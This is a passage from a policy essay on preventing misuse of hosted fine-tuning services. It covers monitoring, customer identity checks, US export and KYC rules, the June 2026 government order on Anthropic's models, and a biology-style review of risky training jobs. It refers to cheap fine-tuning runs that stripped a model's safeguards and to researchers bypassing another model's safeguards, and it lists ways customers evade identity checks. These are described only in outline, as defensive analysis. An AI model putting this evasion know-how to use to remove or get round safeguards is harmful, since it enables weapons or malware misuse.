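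Privacy also affects which checks a provider should prefer. TRACE needs only the weights, so nobody has to read the customer's prompts. An automated classifier reads the prompts but doesn't have to store them or show them to anyone. An auditing agent reads much more, and if it runs on another company's model, as Egler and colleagues' did, the customer's data goes to that company too. The provider could instead run the agent on an open-weight model on its own servers. The one that Egler and colleagues tried, Qwen 2.5 72B, was poor at confirming attacks, but newer ones would presumably do better.

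The most serious intrusion is staff reading a customer's files. If they did this after every alarm, then at the false alarm rate in the example above, they would read the files of about 200 innocent customers for every nine guilty ones. A provider could reasonably scan every job automatically, as long as it tells customers, and let staff open the files only when several different signals indicate misuse. This would miss some malicious jobs, but a provider that routinely read its customers' trade secrets would soon lose customers.

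## Identity checks on customers

Suspending a customer for misuse achieves little if the same person can open a new account with another email address. Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, and they give investigators a name to start with if a modified model is later used in a crime. They are much less effective at stopping harmful customers from opening a first account, because someone planning misuse may well have valid documents and no criminal record.

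No US rule now in force specifically requires a provider to verify who is paying for a small training job, so providers choose which checks to run. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that might have required some providers to verify their customers, but it appears never to have finished it. A different rule, in force since November 19, 2026, concerns far larger amounts of computing.

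### What each step could stop

Banks have long had to check who their customers are, a duty known as know your customer (KYC). At a fine-tuning service, KYC would have five steps.

1. The provider collects a name, an address, contact details and a means of payment. This doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie, though a card number or an IP address may still lead investigators to a real person.
2. It verifies those details, for example by comparing an identity card with a live photograph. This stops throwaway accounts and makes a ban last longer, since a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address.
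3. It screens the verified name against sanctions lists and its own list of banned customers. This stops only people whom somebody has already identified.
4. It watches the account for changes, such as a new owner or logins from an unexpected country. It can also look for links between accounts. A customer who splits a harmful job five ways is easier to catch if all five accounts use the same card.
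5. It reports suspected misuse to the authorities or to other providers. Without this last step, a customer banned from Tinker could take the same script to another service with a compatible interface.

None of these steps reveals what a customer intends to do. A criminal with a clean record would pass every check. Huang and colleagues, who removed GPT-OSS-20B's safeguards on Tinker, would also have passed, because they were researchers with real names and a legitimate purpose.

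KYC is also more effective against abuse that requires many accounts. A spammer may need hundreds, so a limit of one account per person is a serious obstacle. But removing a model's safeguards takes only one account and about $20, and a ban comes too late once the customer has downloaded the checkpoint.

Identity checks are more useful alongside monitoring. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, a detector raised 209 alarms and only nine were real. Suspending all 209 customers would do a lot of damage, but if the service asked them for identification instead, most could provide it in a few minutes. Some of the customers behind the nine real alarms would presumably leave rather than attach their names to the job.

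### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposal applied to American companies that rent out raw computing, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would mainly have required them to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers, and to report to Commerce when a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking.

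The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes the problem it addresses: foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track who their customers are.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 19, 2021 called for the identity checks. Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023 added the reports on AI training and extended the checks to foreign resellers. Both orders relied on a law that gives presidents emergency powers over foreign transactions, which helps explain why the duties concerned only foreign customers.

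An American company would still have had to find out which of its customers were foreign. The rule text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, would have required it to establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". A beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If they were all U.S. persons, the remaining duties wouldn't have applied, but an American-registered company with a foreign beneficial owner would have needed further checks. The definition of a U.S. person included anyone located in the United States, such as a Chinese student in Boston.

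For foreign customers, the company had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

An American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider had to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, using documents, other methods or both. If it couldn't, its written procedures had to set out when it would refuse the customer, restrict the account or monitor it more closely. The provider had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The confidentiality rules made an exception for sharing threat information with other American IaaS providers, which would have helped with customers who move from one provider to another.

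The reporting duty could have covered small jobs. The text defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. The models of concern included those with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to show them. Read literally, these definitions might cover a $20 run on Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, but would probably exclude a run on a model with 4 billion. Commerce left the exact technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which could have exempted small jobs.

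A company also had to report only the training it knew about. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" covered awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and that officials could infer it from wilful blindness. A firm that rents out bare servers may not know what a customer trains on them, but a fine-tuning provider could hardly claim not to know, because its customers choose the model by name.

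i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected strongly, telling Commerce that the proposal had "a number of fatal flaws" and would ultimately harm national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. Both groups had reason to resist new costs or sympathized with companies that did, but doubts about effectiveness predate the proposal. Some respondents to an earlier consultation, which drew 21 comments, told the department that malicious users were savvy enough to avoid identity checks.

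Commerce's proposal seems to have gone no further. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks for foreign customers are based on Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle still revive them.

### Whether a training API counts as infrastructure

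Even if the rule had been finalized, it might not have covered hosted fine-tuning. The proposal defined an IaaS product as one that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the customer run software "that is not predefined". The customer typically controls the operating system, the storage and the applications, while the company controls most of the hardware.

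Tinker fits the first half of that definition better than the second. It provides processing, and the customer decides what the model learns. But the customer's script runs on the customer's own computer, while Tinker's servers carry out a fixed set of commands. The customer never installs a program on those servers or chooses their operating system. One could argue that Tinker is still covered, because the definition includes "managed" services, in which the company handles some of the setup, and because a trained add-on is in a sense new software. That argument seems weak, but a court or the department might accept it.

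Prime Intellect's Lab is a closer case. If a customer writes an environment that contains their own code and runs on Prime Intellect's servers, they are arguably running software that is not predefined. OpenAI's service, which is closing, is further from IaaS than either, because customers upload a file and choose from set grader types.

In the earlier consultation, some respondents asked for a narrow definition that would exclude companies offering only platforms or finished software. Others wanted the definition to be as broad as possible, to catch more foreign hacking. The definition Commerce proposed does not explicitly include or exclude training APIs.

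If training APIs fell outside the definition, identity checks by the companies that supply their hardware would not reveal who was using them. Suppose an American fine-tuning provider rents its GPUs from an American cloud company. The cloud company's customer is the provider, so it would verify that the provider is a U.S. person and check no further. It would not learn who wrote the reward function. The proposal did cover resellers, but a fine-tuning provider sells a different product rather than reselling the infrastructure it rents.

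Oddly, a foreign customer would have had to show identification to rent a single GPU and train a 4-billion-parameter model, but not to use a hosted service, which requires less skill. A law aimed at fine-tuning would need to cover training services by name.

### A vetoed bill and a voluntary one

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to perform KYC checks. Unlike the federal proposal, it would have covered customers of any nationality. Before supplying enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, an operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and intended use. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

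The duty would not have applied to a cheap fine-tuning job. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, with a lower threshold for fine-tuned models. The $20 attack on GPT-OSS-20B involved about 24 million tokens, and that model uses roughly 3.6 billion parameters per token. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the whole job takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the main threshold.

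The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse but would not require them to. Legal permission can matter because a provider that suspects a customer may hesitate to share information for fear of breaching a contract or a privacy law. But a provider that never looks for misuse would have nothing to report, and a voluntary scheme would not make it start looking.

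### The remote access rule of November 2026

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the restriction by renting the same chips in a third country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud.

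The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in any country on a US arms-embargo list that includes China. Officials will consider applications case by case.

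Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the definition of "significant": more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

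$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

and the threshold corresponds to about 758 of these chips (12,000,000 / 15,832). At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, renting that many would cost about $3,000 an hour. The 24 GPUs in the three-server setup for training Inkling come to about 3% of the threshold. The 2,048 GPUs that Thinking Machines Lab used for its main reinforcement learning run on Inkling 2 Small would exceed it, if they were H200s or something faster.

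The rule covers computing on the scale developers need to build models, and a customer who fine-tunes one on a few GPUs uses far less. Many small customers together might still reach that scale. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate, which suggests that a data centre may have to count those customers' use together. On a LoRA service where many customers share one copy of a model, it isn't obvious how much of each chip to count towards each customer.

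Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later begins to supply significant computing to a Chinese-owned company. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts to show people.

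These ownership checks could affect fine-tuning providers, because the rule also covers indirect access to chips. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia that rents GPUs to a provider may ask where the provider's customers have their headquarters. Under a January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires licence applicants to list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, seven places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must also have rigorous KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access.

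The rule has limits as a check on misuse. It concerns exported chips, so a provider whose servers are in the United States needs no licence under it, even for a Chinese customer. It refers to entities and their parent companies, so it does not obviously cover an individual with a personal account. The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, which is a different problem from someone stripping a model's safeguards. The rule also formally cancels most of an earlier set of controls, including the export classification for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster reports, so it adds no obstacle to downloading a checkpoint. Commerce is accepting comments on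 the rule until January 19, 2027.

### One $20 job under each scheme

Suppose two customers each want to spend $20 on removing GPT-OSS-20B's safeguards through an American provider's training API. One is a US citizen in Ohio with a personal account, and the other is a small software company headquartered in Shenzhen, China.

| Scheme | Status | Customer in Ohio | Company in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
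| 2024 Commerce proposal, if the API counts as IaaS | Never finished | Provider establishes that the customer is a U.S. person, then has no further duty | Provider collects and verifies identity, keeps records and may have to report the training |
| 2024 Commerce proposal, if it does not | Never finished | No duty | No duty |
| SB 1047's cluster duty | Vetoed | No duty, job far too small | No duty, job far too small |
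| Cloud Security Act | Bill | Provider may report | Provider may report |
| Remote access rule, servers in the US | In force | No duty | No duty |
| Remote access rule, servers abroad | In force | No duty | Data centre checks ownership, but this job alone is far below the threshold |

Ordinary sanctions law applies in every row. It forbids American companies from dealing with people on the Treasury Department's blocked list, however small the sale, so providers have a reason to screen names, though screening catches only customers who are on a list. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, for instance, excludes anyone on US restricted lists from the company's research grants.

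Almost none of these rules apply to customers in the United States. A domestic fraudster or extremist can remove a model's safeguards just as cheaply as a foreign government's hackers, and without foreign backing, so this exemption is reasonable only if those governments and their hackers are the sole concern. The rules focus on foreign customers more because of the legal powers behind them than because of evidence about who misuses fine-tuning. A KYC duty designed for fine-tuning services would have to cover customers of every nationality, and Congress would probably have to pass it.

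### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic, without notice, to sort its users by nationality. The company had released two closed models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends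 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The order was triggered by a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an incentive to play the finding down, but if its tests were right, most of what the order withheld was available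 elsewhere.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The German broadcaster DW attributes the terms to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to verify its users' nationality. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

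Nationality is especially hard to check. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most American driver's licences don't show citizenship, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get them. Business customers make this harder still. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company may have built the model into internal tools, automated agents or customer services, so the person typing the request may never log in to Anthropic. An employer that gives a foreign employee in Chicago access to such a tool could be breaking the order without sending anything abroad.

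The Anthropic episode is strong evidence against rules that distinguish users by citizenship at short notice, but much weaker evidence against KYC for fine-tuning, where a provider would confirm a customer's name before training starts. Anthropic had one evening to sort users by nationality, which it had never collected, for a model it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A fine-tuning provider has far fewer customers (Prime Intellect counted hundreds during Lab's beta), could check new ones before their first job, and doesn't need to know their nationality to enforce a ban.

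The order also worked, at least in making both models unavailable, because Anthropic ran or could cut off every server that offered them. If a government sent the same order to a fine-tuning provider about GPT-OSS-20B, it would stop that one company from training the model but would not affect copies already downloaded.

### Checks that AI companies already run

OpenAI set the closest precedent by requiring identity verification for reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. Its verification process, introduced in April 2025, gave organisations access to advanced models if someone showed a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025).

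OpenAI's verification process is now stricter. According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for proof of a person's identity, a business's identity or both. An individual needs an original physical document and a device that can photograph it, and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. A business provides its legal name, address and registration details, and accurate information about what it does or how it plans to use the service. OpenAI may check these against official registers and run a risk screening. A customer who fails keeps their existing access but doesn't get the feature that prompted the check.

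Identity checks that depend on risk would suit fine-tuning well. A provider could let anyone train a small model on ordinary tasks and ask for identification only when the customer wants to do something riskier or when monitoring gives it a reason to. Legitimate customers who can't or won't provide documents would lose some features instead of the whole service.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for similar checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Individuals need a physical document and perhaps a selfie, while businesses also supply a registration number. Techzine (2026) reported that Anthropic's revised privacy policy, effective July 8, 2026, allows such requests to users of its Free, Pro and Max plans but doesn't apply to business subscriptions. Anthropic's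 commercial terms require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service.

The fine-tuning market has moved toward fewer identity checks. Fireworks offers free training without requiring a credit card, so there isn't even a payment record, which is one of the few things cloud companies told Commerce they normally collect. The 2024 proposal expressly counted free trials as IaaS products, presumably because a hacker can use a free server as easily as a paid one.

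### Cost and privacy

The direct costs of identity checks look manageable. For illustration, if a verification company charged $2 per person, a provider with 10,000 customers would pay $20,000. If 3% of the checks needed 15 minutes of staff time each, that would add 75 hours of work. Checking a company's owners takes longer than checking a passport. The expense is trivial for a customer who spends hundreds of dollars a month. It matters more for someone who tries the service once with $20, because the check would cost a tenth of what they spend and the wait might put them off.

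Providers probably worry more about losing customers than about the fees for identity checks. Services with compatible interfaces compete for the same users, so the first to require a passport gives its customers a reason to switch. Some respondents to the Commerce Department's first consultation made the same argument about foreign cloud companies. A common rule would remove most of this problem within the United States but would not help elsewhere.

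Identity checks raise serious privacy objections. Much of the anger at Anthropic's new policy concerned Persona. Gizmodo reports that researchers had found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use the company for age checks. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, and that both companies may use them only to verify identity and prevent fraud. Anthropic will, however, hand over data when the law requires it.

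Identity records become more sensitive when a provider also holds the customer's fine-tuning data. A provider that has a customer's legal name and all their prompts and rollouts could reveal a good deal about an unannounced product, a medical project or a journalist's investigation. A thief who broke into the system could learn the same things. Providers can reduce this risk by storing names separately from prompts and rollouts, so that staff who review a suspicious job see an account number instead of a name and need a second person's approval to look up the name.

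Checks also exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries and territories it supports, and neither company accepts digital identity cards. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed result, but Anthropic offers a form for people who have run out of attempts.

### Resellers and borrowed identities

The customer a provider verifies may not be the person who wrote the reward function. A software company might buy access to a training API, add its own interface and let its users fine-tune models through it. The provider would see one verified business running a varied set of jobs. If one of those users trained a model to write malware, the provider could ban the reseller, which would also cut off its honest users, or ask the reseller to identify the user, which it might not be able to do if it hadn't kept records.

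The 2024 proposal would have made American IaaS companies responsible for their foreign resellers, which would have needed their own identification programmes. A fine-tuning provider could write the same duty into its contracts with resellers and require them to give each end user a separate, stable code. The provider would not learn the users' names, but it could block a single user and tell when the reseller's other customers were unaffected. A dishonest reseller could invent the codes, so the provider would still have to compare them with the training records.

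Individuals can borrow identities too. Someone with a stolen passport scan may fail a live selfie check, but a friend or a paid stranger can pass the check and hand over the account. Stealing a verified customer's API key avoids the check. OpenAI's limit of one account per person makes these methods expensive for anyone who needs many accounts, but an attacker who needs only one could probably find a willing person for a few times the price of the training run.

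Using someone else's identity leaves a trail that opening an anonymous account does not. A friend who lends their identity can name the attacker and may face prosecution, and the owner of a stolen API key may notice an unexpected bill. These risks might deter people who are nervous about getting caught or haven't planned far ahead. A provider could make the trail more useful by asking for a new selfie before an unusual job, since the friend would have to help again.

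## Project review modelled on dual-use biology

A customer with a verified identity may still want to train a dangerous model, sometimes for a good reason. A biotech company might ask for a virology assistant that never refuses, because refusals interrupt its scientists' work. A provider would have to judge the project as well as the customer before deciding whether to take the job.

Since 2012 the US government has had rules for reviewing dual use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. This procedure suits researchers who have a grant, an employer and months to wait, but many fine-tuning customers have none of these. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is closer to what a fine-tuning provider does, although it also has gaps.

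### Two lists and a plan

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set the pattern. A project came up for review only if it met two conditions. It had to involve at least one of 15 microbes and toxins, among them the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. It also had to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce, at least one of seven effects:

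1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

A laboratory that tested a standard antibiotic on plague bacteria would meet the first condition but not the second, so the work could continue. A project that met both counted as DURC only if officials also judged that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

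The funding agency then worked out a risk-mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could involve changing the experiment, tightening security, testing whether existing drugs worked against what the experiment produced, or deciding how to publish the findings. If that wasn't enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

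Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the lead scientist now makes the first judgement, stating in writing whether a proposed project falls within the definitions. If it might, the scientist works with a committee at the university or company to weigh the risks and benefits before applying for funding. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a mitigation plan for a national review body, which should respond within 90 days where practicable. The committee then checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

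A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report the problem can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A violation may also count against the scientist's employer, so universities have a strong reason to take the paperwork seriously.

### From the 2012 policy to the one in force

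Much of this oversight grew out of papers published in 2012 which, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, described making a highly virulent pathogen spread more easily. The first policy relied on funding agencies to find such projects. A companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions a formal role in the review, and a third framework in 2017 added a separate process for research that might create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

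The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined all three and covered more agents. It kept the two-part trigger for its first category of research. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* passed this rule on to the university's scientists, who had to declare in the proposal any project that used an agent on one list and was expected to produce an outcome on another. A second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions had a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025.

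On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a microbe more dangerous properties. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing such work with too little oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took 441. In the meantime, the order suspended federally funded work that might qualify as dangerous.

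The replacement policy, dated July 20, 2026, supersedes those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, confirms on its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that it replaced the 2024 version. The seven effects are almost the same as in 2012, but the new policy has no list of agents. Any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can cause disease or other harm now counts, provided the research could have "significant negative societal consequences".

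The consequences are also harsher. Research that meets the definition gets no federal money, while research that might meet it needs approval from the funding agency after the national review. A mitigation plan was a way to do risky work more safely in 2012, but its purpose in 2026 is to make sure that the prohibited work doesn't happen.

The new system was not yet fully in place in late 2026. A week after the policy came out, the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the agency was working with others to implement it. Agencies had until November 17 to send guidance to research institutions, which have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the reviews are in place.

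### Research done only on computers

Training a model to answer virology questions involves no virus, so it mostly falls outside these rules. The 2012 policy counted bioinformatics and modelling as life sciences, but it covered only projects that involved a listed agent. The 2024 policy placed computer models under voluntary guidance. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research meant to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to create or modify the agent in a laboratory.

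The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan, which warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. An American university could therefore fine-tune Inkling to design viral proteins without breaking the new policy, and would need to consider the policy only when someone wanted to make one of those proteins.

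### How well the reviews have worked

There is too little published evidence to show how many dangerous experiments these reviews have prevented. The 2012 policy required agencies to regularly report the number of DURC projects to the White House, but not to publish it. The new national body must report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their projects raised no concern, but it doesn't have to audit any.

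Complaints about unclear scope are easier to find. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* examined the 2012 and 2017 frameworks and identified "substantial gaps". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, some oversight documents impose requirements while others only give advice, and some cover only selected agents or only federally funded work.

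The 2026 policy may have replaced old ambiguities with new ones. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American reaction, quotes two critics. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar fears that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

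虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay halted under the new policy. About half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some are on antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The government may have good reasons for some of these suspensions, but the mix suggests that a broad trigger catches a lot of fairly ordinary medical research. A fine-tuning provider that sent every job mentioning a virus to a committee would probably delay a lot of ordinary work too.

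### A two-part trigger for training jobs

A provider could adapt the two lists from 2012 by listing subjects in one and training goals in the other. A human would review a job only if its subject and its training goal were both listed.

| Sensitive subjects | Sensitive training goals |
|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins capable of mass harm | Refusing fewer requests |
| Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Planning or troubleshooting practical work on a listed subject |
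| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Predicting changes that would cause one of the seven effects |
| Breaking into computer systems | Getting past detection or screening |

At the start of a job, the customer would declare its subject and goal, describe what the reward function scores, and name the intended users. The provider would compare this declaration with the results of its automated checks on the prompts and rollouts. A customer who declared a chemistry tutor and then sent thousands of questions about nerve agents would have to explain the mismatch.

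Requiring both a listed subject and a listed goal keeps the number of reviews manageable, because the overlap should usually be much smaller than either group. Suppose that out of 10,000 jobs, 200 concern a listed subject, 500 have a listed goal and 20 meet both conditions. At two hours each, reviewing every job on a listed subject would take 400 hours, reviewing every job with a listed goal would take 1,000, and reviewing only the 20 that meet both conditions would take 40.

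The biological version is too narrow for language models. Making one bacterium resistant to a drug doesn't change the other species in the freezer, but training a model to stop refusing one kind of request can make it stop refusing others, as Microsoft's single-prompt attack demonstrated. A novelist who trains a model to write violent fiction without refusing would have a listed goal and an unlisted subject, but could end up with a model that also answers questions about pathogens.

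So for training that reduces refusals, the reviewer should check what information the original model can provide about the listed subjects, even if the customer's prompts never mention them. That would send many more jobs to review, perhaps most of the 500 in the example. The provider could reduce that number by applying this stricter test only to its most capable models. The novelist could then use a small model without review. Such a model is probably good enough for dialogue and of little use to a weapons programme.

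### Three projects

A school software company wants to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B as a chemistry tutor. The reward function gives points for correct answers and for offering a hint before the full solution. The job starts at once because chemistry in general isn't a listed subject and better teaching isn't a listed goal. A crude keyword filter might have stopped it, since any chemistry course mentions poisonous gases and explosive reactions.

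The tutor could still lose some of its safeguards by accident, as the reasoning models tested by Yong and Bach did. Reviewers can't predict this from a declaration, so the company should test the finished model before giving it to children. The company would also have to update its declaration if it later added, for example, a course for emergency workers on the chemistry of nerve agents. That chemistry is a listed subject, but teaching people to recognise and treat poisoning is not a listed goal, so the job could probably continue without a review.

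The second customer is a university laboratory that wants Inkling to help design a vaccine against a dangerous virus. The model proposes altered versions of one viral protein, and the reward function scores each version on how strongly it is predicted to bind to protective antibodies. The subject is on the list, but whether the goal is too depends on how one reads the list, because a model that predicts which changes preserve antibody binding has also learned something about which changes destroy it. Reversing the sign of the score would make the same training favour proteins that escape the antibodies.

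A reviewer should assess this job and should probably approve it with conditions. The laboratory could restrict the designs to the isolated protein, limit access to named staff and keep examples of refusals in the training data. The reviewer would also need to see the reward function. On Tinker it stays on the customer's computer, so the laboratory would have to hand over a copy, and the provider could check only indirectly that the training run used that function.

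This kind of case has been hard to write rules for in biology too. The 2012 list exempted research that disrupted immunity if there was a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 version drops those words and has reviewers weigh the benefit of new medical products against the possible harm. A provider would need someone able to make that judgement, and an engineer who maintains GPU servers usually can't.

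The third project, the biotech company's virology assistant, matches both lists. The main difficulty is that it is meant never to refuse. The company's scientists may be right that their current model turns down routine questions about growing cells or reading test results. The reviewer could suggest rewarding the model for good answers to several hundred such questions while keeping its refusals for requests to make a virus more dangerous. That would fix the refusals of routine questions without creating a model that helps anyone with any request.

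If the company accepts, the provider can train the narrower assistant. If it insists on a model with no refusals, the provider should ask for a specific reason and turn the job down if the company can't give one. The provider should be quicker to refuse an anonymous customer who makes the same request. Either customer could still remove an open-weight model's refusals elsewhere, but the company's scientists would probably prefer an assistant that is good at their work to one that merely answers every request.

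### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

DURC rules work mainly because violators can lose public funding. A university that depends on federal grants will appoint a committee, train its staff and keep records, because losing five years of funding would be ruinous. A customer who pays $20 with a personal card has no grant to lose, and the most the provider can do is close the account.

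Privately funded research is a known gap in the biology rules too. A university that takes federal money must look for dangerous projects among its privately funded work and report them every year, but the government only encourages wholly private laboratories to adopt similar procedures. Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy to govern and track research without federal funding. The 2026 policy states that stopping all of it would take new law.

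The national body's 90-day target is also far too slow for training jobs that finish within hours. Even the emergency procedure for biology allows up to 30 days. A customer facing a month's wait for a three-hour job would go to another provider, unless every provider imposed the same wait.

Self-identification is also a poor defence against people with bad intentions. It works reasonably well in biology because most scientists don't want to start an epidemic, and the danger is that they overlook a risk or publish something they shouldn't, as with the vaccine laboratory. Someone who wants a model for making weapons would hide this by describing the job as training a chemistry tutor.

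A biology committee can stop an experiment before the dangerous organism exists, whereas a fine-tuning provider can withhold only the extra training, because anyone can already download the model it starts with.

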